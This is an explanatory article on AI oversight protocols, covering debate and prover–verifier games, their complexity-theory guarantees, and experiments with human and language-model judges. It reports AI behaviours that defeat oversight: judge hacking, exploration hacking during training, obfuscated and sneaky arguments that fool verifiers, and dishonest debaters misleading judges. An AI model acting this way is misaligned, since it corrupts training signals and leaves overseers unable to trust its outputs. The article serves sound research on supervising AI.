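# What language-model debate and legibility experiments show about the assumptions of oversight protocols

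## What the protocols promise and what they assume

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that is too long or too technical for the supervisor to check directly. Developers train language models partly by rewarding outputs that a judge rates as good. If the judge cannot tell a good output from a bad one that looks good, training will reward both.

Several proposed oversight protocols borrow from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is valid. The verifier should accept valid statements and, with high probability, reject invalid ones. If the prover is an AI model and the verifier is a person, this guarantee looks a lot like what a supervisor wants.

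In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, whose verdict decides their reward. In a prover–verifier game, one system offers a solution with its reasoning, and a weaker system accepts or rejects it. Theorists can prove that honesty wins in both games, but only by assuming a lot about the players.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate game at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss. The developer trains the debaters by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself and learns from the verdicts, much as the program AlphaZero learned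 Go.

"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its running example. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The possible points and counterpoints form a huge branching tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses for leaving her path. The hope is that one path, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game, even without understanding the individual moves.

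All of this assumes that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Their proofs covered only idealised players.

### What a polynomial-time judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or tens of thousands of years on a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second.

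The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer, and NP contains those for which such an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy because it means looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, either, and whether P equals NP remains an open question.

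In the 2018 theory an algorithm H takes the place of the human judge. H can be any polynomial-time procedure that reads a question q and a transcript and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Without debaters, H can only answer questions in P. If one system may hand it a piece of evidence x, it can handle NP, because the answer is "yes" whenever some x makes H(q, x) = 1. Now add an opponent. Alice argues for "yes" with a statement x, and Bob argues for "no" with a reply y. Alice can force a win exactly when

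∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge says yes". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and, as far as anyone knows, brings new questions within reach.

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer may need exponentially many steps to answer one, because it can reuse memory but not time. Working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go is a PSPACE problem.

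According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The short proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE question can be written as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses with a polynomial-time check at the end. Alice chooses the values in the "there is" clauses, Bob chooses the values in the "for every" clauses, and the judge runs the check. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is "yes", and Bob has one if it is "no".

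A single prover can also reach PSPACE in the classical theory, so the second debater needs some justification. The single-prover result works by translating the computation into algebra. Chen and colleagues point out that such results assume a computation with a precise mathematical description, whereas some steps in oversight consist of asking a person, whose judgment is a black box. The debate theorem still holds when the computation includes calls to a black box. But Chen and colleagues criticize debate for needing two equally able models, one of them truthful. They construct single-prover protocols for restricted cases, such as computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change.

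Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies only, and they did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They argued that the quality of supervision need not be what limits a trained system. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that computation is the right thing to model. Any physical computer, whatever its software, is probably no better than an ordinary or quantum computer at the worst cases of NP-hard problems. They think an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from facts and patterns it has learned. If they are right, a proof about what unlimited debaters could do is fairly weak evidence about what trained ones will do.

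### A dispute over eight numbers

A small example shows how a judge can settle a question without redoing the work. Alice and Bob can see the whole list 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9, 4, which adds up to 39. The judge can only add two numbers together and look up one entry in the list.

Alice claims that the total is 40. The rules require her to split the claim, so she says that the first four numbers add up to 20 and the last four add up to 20. The judge confirms that 20 + 20 = 40. Bob knows that the last four numbers add up to 19, so he disputes that half. Alice splits it again, giving 6 as the sum of the first pair, 5 and 1, and 14 as the sum of the second pair, 9 and 4. Bob disputes the 14. At the third split Alice must state the two numbers themselves, and she says 10 and 4 to reach 14. Bob disputes the 10. The judge looks up the seventh number, finds a 9, and Alice loses.

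Alice could have hidden her error elsewhere but not removed it, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong too, all the way down to a single number. If she had said 39, all her splits could have been true and Bob would have had no error to point to, so her best opening move is to give the right answer.

The judge did three additions and read one number out of eight. With about a million numbers, 20 halvings would be enough. Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to counting the primes among all numbers of up to n bits. Alice states counts for ever smaller ranges, Bob picks the range he disputes, and the judge finally tests one number for primality. Exact counting of this kind seems much harder than checking, though this too is unproven. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can count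 the solutions to NP problems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows more generally that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of transcript bits the judge needs to inspect grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

Bob's workload is different, because he could identify the incorrect half only by knowing the correct sums. Adding eight numbers is easy, but a system playing Bob in the prime-counting debate has to know how many primes are in each disputed range.

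### Provers and verifiers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game for school mathematics in which a prover writes a solution and a smaller verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. No opponent replies to the prover in a prover–verifier game. Instead, the same prover acts as the adversary during training, when it is sometimes told to be "sneaky" and is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

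Theorists describe a good outcome with two properties. Completeness means the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions, and soundness means no prover in the allowed class can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues' version of completeness also requires the helpful prover's solutions to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) makes correctness a separate condition. Without a correctness condition, a prover that is always wrong would be trivially complete, since it never produces a correct solution for the verifier to reject. The same paper has a stricter version of soundness that covers every possible wrong solution, not only those that a certain class of provers would write.

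When the verifier makes mistakes, improving one of the two properties can weaken the other. Suppose a verifier runs ten checks and accepts a claim only if it passes all of them. If a false claim has a 50 percent chance of passing each check, it passes all ten about once in a thousand times. But if the verifier also wrongly fails true claims on 2 percent of checks, it will reject about 18 percent of them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off for human verifiers, who get tired and have limited attention. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language-model verifier may also reject good arguments and miss flawed ones when a problem is near the limit of the model's ability.

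### The six premises

The guarantees above hold for ideal players. For real ones they depend on six premises, the first five of which concern debate.

1. **The judge is reliable on the small claims that reach it.** In the example, the judge had to recognise a 9. A human judge may face a claim that touches on something they already believe, and people tend to rate arguments by whether they like the conclusion. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to wash out over the course of training. They worry about systematic errors, because debaters can learn to exploit a judge who is wrong in the same direction every time.

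2. **The truth has an advantage.** Between equally able debaters, the one defending the true answer should tend to win. Optimal play guarantees this in the theorem, but people and language models don't play optimally. "Equally able" matters as well. Irving and colleagues note that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Self-play helps here, since both debaters can be copies of the same model.

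3. **Training reaches the good equilibrium.** An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In the good one, both debaters are honest, but self-play might never get there. Irving and colleagues imagine a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater who starts lying again. A capable model might also avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Lechner and colleagues prove that there are even problems where two opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, while two cooperating ones can do so after a constant number of mistakes.

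4. **Disputes narrow to something checkable.** A wrong total always leaves a wrong half for Bob to point at. Other arguments are less convenient. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that is true if most of the published papers on it are both correct and supportive. Say there are 99 papers and Alice counts 66 in favour. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't belong there, and Bob has about a one in four chance of hitting one at random. If she counts only 50 in favour, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and Bob may have to check them all.

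5. **Honest play is affordable.** The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters have a budget, and a dishonest one can spend it on an obfuscated argument, which is a wrong argument with so many steps that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the flaw. Later protocols, such as the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, try to keep the cost of honesty down.

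6. **For prover–verifier games, correct labels exist and the verifier resists every prover in the class.** Kirchner and colleagues trained on school mathematics problems with known answers, and they used those answers both to teach the verifier and to reward the prover. Oversight matters most for tasks that have no answer key. Soundness is also a claim about every prover in the class, while any test can only try some of them.

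### What an experiment can show

No experiment can refute the PSPACE theorem, because it is a conditional statement. If a debate between real models ends with the judge believing the liar, a premise did not hold. An experiment can show whether a premise holds for certain players on certain questions, but one bad result can have several explanations. The judge may have been careless, or the honest debater may have been too weak to make the case.

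The 2018 paper includes a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate version, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. This fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest player did not have to commit to one false digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess.

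This is decent evidence for a truth advantage in that game, and it also shows how much a single rule can matter. It doesn't show whether training leads to honest play, because the players were not trained. They searched through possible moves with full access to the judge. The judge's disadvantage was that it saw less of the image, whereas the concern in oversight is a judge that is less capable at the task than the systems it judges. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that the experiment substitutes missing knowledge for missing capability.

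Random pixels are also a rather weak comparison, because they don't show what the judge would have done with pixels chosen by one interested party with no opponent. Later experiments test this with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer, nobody argues back, and the judge may ask questions. Zhang and colleagues credit this baseline to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. In the usual design, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent is probably the reason, since the judge hears from a knowledgeable system in both cases.

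Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half of the time strongly affects the results. A judge who believes every consultant will score exactly 50 percent. If the consultant could choose its own answer and was right nine times out of ten, the same judge would score 90 percent. The gap between debate and consultancy therefore depends partly on how often the experimenters made the consultant argue for a wrong answer, and real AI systems may be wrong much more or much less than half of the time.

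Experiments also differ in what they count as success. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right, while answer accuracy is how often the system being trained or selected gives a right answer, whatever the judge says. The two can move in opposite directions. In judge hacking, a model that learns, for example, that its judge trusts long, confident arguments can win more verdicts while getting more questions wrong. Debaters might also learn to explain themselves better, which would raise judge accuracy while the model's answers stay as good as they were.

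For a developer, answer accuracy is usually the goal. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody has to run the debate after training, because the user only needs the answer that a debater states at the start. Judge accuracy matters because the verdicts are the training signal, and a fairly small number of wrong verdicts can lead to many wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues study a learner that never sees the true answers and only receives verdicts. They show that on some problems the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts can force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. So if d is 10, a judge who errs 20 times could cause the learner to give on the order of 200 wrong answers.

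## Judges who cannot see the source text

The early positive results for debate in ordinary language come from experiments in which the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. The design resembles the MNIST experiment, with a story in place of the image and short quotations in place of pixels.

### Stories, questions and quotations

Most of these experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and most are fiction, largely science fiction. Writers read a whole text and then wrote questions with four possible answers. Two groups of people tried to answer every question. One group had unlimited time to read, while the other had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, plus 5 seconds to choose. Questions that most of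 the hurried readers got wrong went into the "hard" half of the dataset. Readers with unlimited time still answer 89.1 percent of the hard questions correctly when three of them vote.

For a debate, the experimenters keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assign one to each debater. The judge sees the question, both answers and what the debaters write. Debaters can quote from the story, and the judge can tell which quotations actually appear in the text. A debater can still misrepresent a passage or leave out an inconvenient one, but can't pass off an invented passage as a real one.

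### Two null results from 2022

A group at New York University first tried a milder restriction, letting judges see the story only briefly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and support each argument with one to three snippets from the story. They then gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds per question, with either the story alone, the story and snippets, or the story, snippets and arguments. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and snippets but no arguments.

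One possible reason the arguments had not helped judges was that the writers never answered each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 preselected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges chose the right answer 74.8 percent of the time when they saw only the story and snippets, and 72.2 percent of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, not a significant difference. Judges could also abstain, and did so more often when the experimenters made abstaining more attractive, but the arguments still had no effect.

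This is fairly weak evidence against debate, because a judge who can skim the story may give the debaters little attention. The more interesting result, on snippets, suggests that judges wanted the relevant passages and found little use for the reasoning around them.

### Debates between people

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges no access to the story. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from a university debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. The experimenters used hard questions about science fiction stories and excluded questions that a sentence or two of context could settle. In 91 percent of the debates, the judge's initial probabilities were between 45 and 55 percent, so prior knowledge hardly helped.

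The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8 percent of an average story. The judge could ask questions, and on each turn stated how likely each answer was. The judge's score was

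log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50–50 immediately scores −1. One who stops at 90 percent after two extra rounds scores about −0.25 if that answer is right and −3.42 if it is wrong. The rule therefore rewards honest probabilities and makes long debates slightly costly.

In the consultancy condition, the consultant had the usual 50% chance of being assigned the right answer rather than the wrong one. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so a round could contain as much text as in a debate. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending, so a consultant who refused to give evidence would have looked suspicious. Michael and colleagues also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, but still used human judges.

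| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, and Michael and colleagues put the best achievable accuracy at about 92.5 percent. By that standard, 84 percent is pretty good. The comparison with consultancy is less secure. The difference is significant (p = 0.04), and stayed barely significant when the experimenters controlled for who was judging, but the counts are compatible with a true gap from about zero to about 20 points. The experimenters also didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, four months after they began collecting debates, so participants had more practice with debate.

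The scores look worse than the accuracies. In every condition except human debate, the average judge would have scored higher by saying 50–50 at the start and stopping there, partly because judges were too confident. Even in human debates, when judges were at least 95 percent sure, they were right only 88 percent of the time.

Michael and colleagues also tagged each wrong verdict in the human sessions with one or more causes. Each condition had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough. In consultancy, 52 percent of the mistakes involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

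The most common problem in debate was that the honest debater failed to present important evidence, which happened in 46 percent of the judges' mistakes. In 38 percent the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29 percent the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. In a quarter of the mistakes the judge stopped after the opening round, before either debater could respond to the other. Requiring a second round would fix this. More skilled debaters would probably miss less evidence, but they would also be better at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have overlooked strategies that would have won. The experiment therefore supports the view that the honest side has an advantage when skilled people debate these questions, but it does not show whether that advantage would remain if the debaters were much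 stronger.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was even worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74 percent when it defended the right one. This helps explain why consultancy did as well as debate when GPT-4 was making the arguments.

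Michael and colleagues see a trend here, with more skilled arguers making debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. But the trend has only two data points, people and GPT-4, and these differ in more than debating skill. In particular, GPT-4's developer had trained it to be helpful and honest. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested the trend using the same design with models optimised to persuade.

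### Trained debaters and a trained judge

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, replaced all the human participants with versions of the language model Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single essay without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had struggled to engage with each other over several rounds. Software tagged each quotation as verified or unverified, and Radhakrishnan instructed the judge to trust only the verified ones.

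The debater learned by self-play, with one model writing both essays. The judge model gave each answer a score before converting the scores into probabilities. Each essay's reward was its own answer's score minus the other answer's score, so the game was zero-sum. An extra reward for generally good writing proved unnecessary. The judge learned from the answer key to pick the right answer after reading both essays.

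On 500 questions held out from training, judge accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, which saw the question and the two answers but no essays, stayed at about 67 percent even after training. The essays added about 6 points to accuracy at first and 11 by the end. The blind judge still scored well above the 50 percent expected from chance, so the model could often pick the right answer from the wording or perhaps had memorized some of the stories.

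The debaters improved too. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman put their gain at about 100 points of Elo, a chess rating system in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. But Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between a pair of debaters' skill and judge accuracy. The rise to 77.7 percent comes from comparing earlier and later judges across all the debaters, so it is mainly evidence that the judge got better at reading debates. Accuracy also depended heavily on the skill gap between the two debaters, which is a problem for premise 2 when they are not equally able.

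Before Radhakrishnan began training the judge alongside the debater, the debater had learned to open its essays for wrong answers by conceding that the other answer might look correct at first glance. The judge favored essays that opened this way, which is a small case of judge hacking. Training the judge in parallel fixed the problem but required an answer key.

None of these experiments measured answer accuracy, because the experimenters told the debaters which answers to defend. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called this a gap in the evidence.

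### What a verified quotation settles

A verified quotation serves the same purpose as the judge's lookup in the dispute over eight numbers. The debater chooses which passage of the story to quote, and the system guarantees that the passage exists, so the judge doesn't have to decide. The experimenters have therefore built part of premise 1, the judge's reliability on small claims, into the game.

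The judge still has to decide what the passage means. One debate in the Anthropic update concerns where a character named Dan takes his companion Blote. The debater defending the false answer, "the time machine factory", used only verified quotations, in which Dan finds a company called Time, Incorporated in a directory and points out a building. The right answer is "a prison". Its defender quoted the best evidence for it, a passage with a barred door and a remark about a place where people "do time", but the software marked the quotation as unverified, which can happen after a harmless copying error.

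Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed an idealised version of this game. Each debater can reveal N facts, all of them true, and the judge updates on every fact by the rules of probability but ignores that the debaters selected it. The truth wins if the answer depends on at most N facts, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone, but if it depends on N + 1 facts, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

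For example, suppose a claim is true only if ten separate events all happened, and each debater can reveal nine facts. The honest debater shows that nine of the events happened, and the opponent talks about something else. If the judge thinks the tenth event is as likely as not to have happened, the judge will give the claim a 50 percent chance of being true, even though all ten events happened.

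Most QuALITY questions can be answered from part of the text. Readers judged that only 26.1 percent of the hard ones need a third or more of it as context. In the human debates, judges saw an average of 3.5 percent of the story, just under 1,000 characters, before reaching a verdict.

### Retrieving evidence or checking an argument

As in the MNIST experiment, the judges lacked information rather than ability. Most of them could presumably have answered the questions by reading the story, and Bowman conceded in his talk that a long enough debate would let them read it. The debaters quote something on every turn, so the judge could eventually read the whole story and ignore the arguments. At 500 characters a round, this would take about 55 rounds. By contrast, seeing all of a proof doesn't help a judge who can't follow it.

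Debate might therefore raise judge accuracy just by finding the right passages. The 2022 result on snippets suggests this, as do the mistakes in consultancy, where the judge often never saw the key evidence. The amount of quotation can't explain the improvement, since human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8 percent against 3.5) and their judges did worse. The choice of passages probably matters, because two people searching a story for opposite reasons will find passages that one biased searcher would leave out. This is useful, but it could work just as well if the debaters gave the judge their quotations without any arguments.

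Michael and colleagues suggest that debate does more than supply judges with quotations. A claim also becomes more credible when a knowledgeable opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes anything. That would be much closer to how debate is meant to work in theory, and it would explain why debaters could persuade judges with less quotation than consultants. But their data fit both explanations. A direct test would show some judges only the quotations from a debate. Parrish and colleagues ran a comparison like this, but their judges could also consult the story. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Radhakrishnan reports one for judges who could not.

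Two later findings fit the retrieval explanation fairly well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) found that judges were no more accurate after two turns of debate than after one, even though debaters can rebut each other only in the second. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that judges given a debate were more accurate than judges given neither a debate nor the article, but no more accurate than judges given the article.

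### Is a hidden text a fair model of expertise?

There are good reasons to hide the source text from the judge. Patients have not read the medical literature and defendants have not read the case law, so both depend on experts to bring up the parts that matter. Language models have been trained on far more text than any supervisor could read, and Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story simulates this situation more closely than letting the judge skim it. Lechner and colleagues think an AI's advantage will come from the facts and patterns it has learned, which also makes an information gap look less artificial. Radhakrishnan thought a capability gap was probably closer to the situation that will eventually matter, but that experiments with an information gap were more likely to work with the models of 2023.

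A lot of expertise can't be quoted. A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans may recognise a tumour without being able to point to a sentence that proves it. Michael and colleagues list such knowledge, learned from many examples, as an open problem for debate. The patterns Lechner and colleagues have in mind may be mostly of this kind.

Fiction also makes quotations unusually strong evidence. If a story says that a door had bars, it had bars. A verified quotation from a medical study shows only that the study contains those words, and the study may be wrong. The judge would also have to assess the source, which is often the hard part of the job. People also have no strong opinions about an unfamiliar story, whereas they often do about medicine or politics.

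The hidden-text results are decent evidence that debate helps a competent person get the truth from informants who know more and can't be trusted, at least when the person can verify their sources. They are much weaker evidence that it helps a judge who would fail at the task even with all the material. Kenton and colleagues made this objection in 2024 and added tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. Carro, Mester and colleagues likewise gave their debaters no privileged access to the answers and relied instead on a difference in general capability (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026).

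## Weaker judges who see the whole problem

The judge in the debate theorem can read the whole question and lacks only the computing power to answer it. Experiments with such a judge are a harder test for debate than experiments that hide a text from the judge. A judge who has the whole problem can try to solve it alone, so debate is useful only if the judge does better with it than without it.

### Nine tasks and four judges

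Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 128 questions from each of nine existing question sets and reduced each question to two possible answers. In three of the sets, the questions come with an article that only the debaters could read, as in the QuALITY experiments. In another five, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These five cover grade-school mathematics, synthetic logic puzzles, popular misconceptions, exam questions on many subjects and graduate-level science. The ninth has college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

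Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debates lasted three rounds. For each speech, the debater wrote four versions and kept the one it rated most persuasive. This is a form of best-of-N, which means drawing N outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one. Researchers use it as a low-compute substitute for training.

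Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on the tasks where nothing was hidden from them. Earlier work had shown this only when a text was hidden from the judge. But Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the standard setup assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Debate compared much less favorably with judges answering the question on their own. On the five text-only datasets where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 was more accurate with a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, so its result is little evidence about oversight. The other two judges show a small benefit at best, and one p-value of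 0.037 among four judges is fairly weak evidence for it.

Kenton and colleagues read the transcripts of 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Premise 1 failed in these debates, because the dispute had reached a small claim and the judge got it wrong. The other 12 debates were about popular misconceptions, and in half of them the question was ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to find a reading that supported its answer.

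Most changes to the set-up made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and about as accurate with ordinary speeches as with speeches picked as the best of four. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either had no significant effect or made it less accurate, perhaps because weak judges then ignored better reasoning from the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers tune models to answer questions rather than judge debates, so some training as a judge might help. Radhakrishnan's judge did improve with training, but it judged debates about texts it couldn't see, and its training used the correct answers.

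The study's results on the truth advantage are more favourable. When debaters of different strengths argued against each other, each won more often with the right answer than with the wrong one. On tasks where the judge saw the whole problem, however, this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill, and better debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate. Honesty training may also have handicapped debaters defending the wrong answer, as it may have done with GPT-4 in the earlier experiments.

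### When the debater picks the answer

In real use, an AI system would give the answer it prefers instead of being told to argue for a wrong one, and the judge would have to notice when that preferred answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied "open" versions of both games. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In open debate, one debater does the same and the other must oppose it.

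Judges in open consultancy agreed with the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the first debater was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. On tasks with nothing hidden, these two effects roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy was about the same. On tasks with hidden articles, overall accuracy was higher in open consultancy.

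Two judges with the same accuracy can reward very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A judge who accepts every answer is right 80 percent of the time and rewards all 20 mistakes. A judge who accepts 68 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the wrong ones is also right 80 percent of the time, but rewards only 8 mistakes. If the verdicts are used to train the model, the second judge is probably better, because rewarding every answer can't teach the model to make fewer mistakes.

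### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and let both sides choose what to argue. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of speeches, the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

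The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions can be checked with hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For any class of cases, the F1 score is

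F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases in the class that the judge labels correctly, FP is the number it puts in the class by mistake, and FN is the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for right solutions and the F1 score for wrong ones. Say 74 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 74 percent, but its F1 score is 0.85 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.43. The measure therefore punishes a judge for approving everything, which is what consultancy tends to encourage.

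The experiments tested five pairings of a stronger model, which played both proposer and critic, with a weaker judge. The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
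| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

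In the three pairings that improved, the judges mainly got better at rejecting wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts in which they accepted a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected barely changed.

About half of debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing came from the wording of the judge's instructions, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the solution. In some cases the judge then invented a bug and overruled a proposer and critic who were both right. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this as the more reliable estimate, which is why the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

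### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped when the critic had a "usable advantage". For this, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check whether the critique is correct rather than just summarise it.

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program only rejected totals below n. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs from the problem, added one trivial case and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge wrote a new three-node test, saw the program fail it and correctly rejected the program.

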